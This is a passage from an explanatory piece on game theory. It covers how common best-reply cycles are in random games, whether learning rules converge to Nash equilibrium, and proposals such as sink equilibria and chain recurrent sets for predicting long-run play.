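A proof that learning fails in some games does not establish that it fails in most. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and looked for best-reply cycles. These are loops of moves that players repeat when they take turns choosing the best response to each other's last move. Shapley's game has one with six steps. When each player has two options and their payoffs are unrelated, only two of the 16 possible patterns of best responses form a cycle.

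Cycles become much more common as the number of options grows and the players' interests become more opposed. If each player has 10 options and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (2021), Wiese and Heinrich calculated the share of games in which players always reach an equilibrium if they take turns choosing their best response. This share goes to zero as the number of players or options increases.

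Pangallo and colleagues then tested whether cycles also trap more realistic learners. They simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 options per player, starting each game from 100 different points. For each game, they divided the number of options per player that belong to cycles by that number plus the number of equilibria in which nobody randomises. A game with one such equilibrium and one cycle in which each player uses two options scores 2/3. This fraction explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. Experiments with people support some of the rules, so the result is probably relevant to human learning. The fraction is less useful for a single game, because some rules often converged in a game where others did not.

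The larger doubt is whether random games resemble the ones people play. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with Robert May's work on ecosystems. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, although many real ones have lasted a very long time, and ecologists have studied the difference ever since. Games that people design, or that survive because they work, may likewise reach equilibrium more easily than random ones. The rule of the road is a clear example, since drivers have two options and almost identical interests, and pairs who take turns adjusting reach an equilibrium at once.

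People also have resources that the theorems leave out. A driver does not know an oncoming driver's exact payoffs but knows that neither wants to crash, and an uncoupled rule cannot use even that knowledge. People also talk, make mistakes and remember more than the current state. The results on computing equilibria concern how difficulty grows with the size of a game, so they don't rule out finding the equilibrium of a three-by-three game by hand.

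The theorems refute a common defence of Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it in any game. Someone who expects ten firms with dozens of possible prices each to reach equilibrium needs a reason beyond the firms' intelligence and patience, one specific to that market, such as a potential function or long experience with the same rivals.

### Cycles as predictions

If players of Shapley's game reliably end up in the six-step cycle, it makes sense to predict the cycle. Economists had suggested this by the 1990s, and from the same line of thought came the average over the cycle, which Cason and colleagues tested in the laboratory. Computer scientists have since looked for a general version of the idea.

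Biggar and Papadimitriou map a game by drawing a point for every combination of choices, and an arrow from one combination to another if a single player gains by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations where following the arrows can lead from any one to any other, but never out of the group. In the drivers' game, both keeping left is one sink equilibrium and both keeping right is another. In Shapley's game, the arrows from the three cells where neither player gets a payoff all lead into the six-step cycle, which is the only sink equilibrium.

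Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a sink equilibrium that is a single cycle attracts players both under the replicator equation and when they move gradually towards their best responses. They also found an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable. A cycle that is stable under one of the two rules is always stable under the other, which removes much of the worry that predicted cycles depend on the modeller's choice of rule. However, the test only checks a proposed cycle, and finding the stable cycles of a large game may still be hard.

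When two players follow a stable cycle of four steps, their average choices approach a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium is still a fair summary of their play. With longer cycles, as in Shapley's game, the averages do not settle if the game has an equilibrium that uses every option. Payoffs in a cycle can also differ greatly from those in equilibrium. In Jordan's game, the players also fall into a six-step cycle. Two of the three players succeed at each step, compared with an average of 1.5 in equilibrium. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found versions of the game in which payoffs in the cycle exceed those in equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

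Some games lead to neither a single point nor a simple cycle. For these, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes predicting all the states to which players could return if arbitrarily small errors occasionally nudged them. This prediction can be very vague. On the disc where every point moves upwards, for example, it includes the whole disc. *α-Rank* uses a related idea to evaluate competing strategies by where an evolutionary process takes them.

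Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras would go further and define the meaning of a game as a function. The function takes where the players might start and gives the probability that they end up in each of the long-run patterns of the replicator equation. In the drivers' game, it would separate the populations that end up on the left from those that end up on the right, which a list of equilibria cannot do. The three researchers conjecture that a computer could work out these patterns efficiently for any game, but nobody has proved it, so the function could turn out to be as hard to compute as the equilibrium it would replace.
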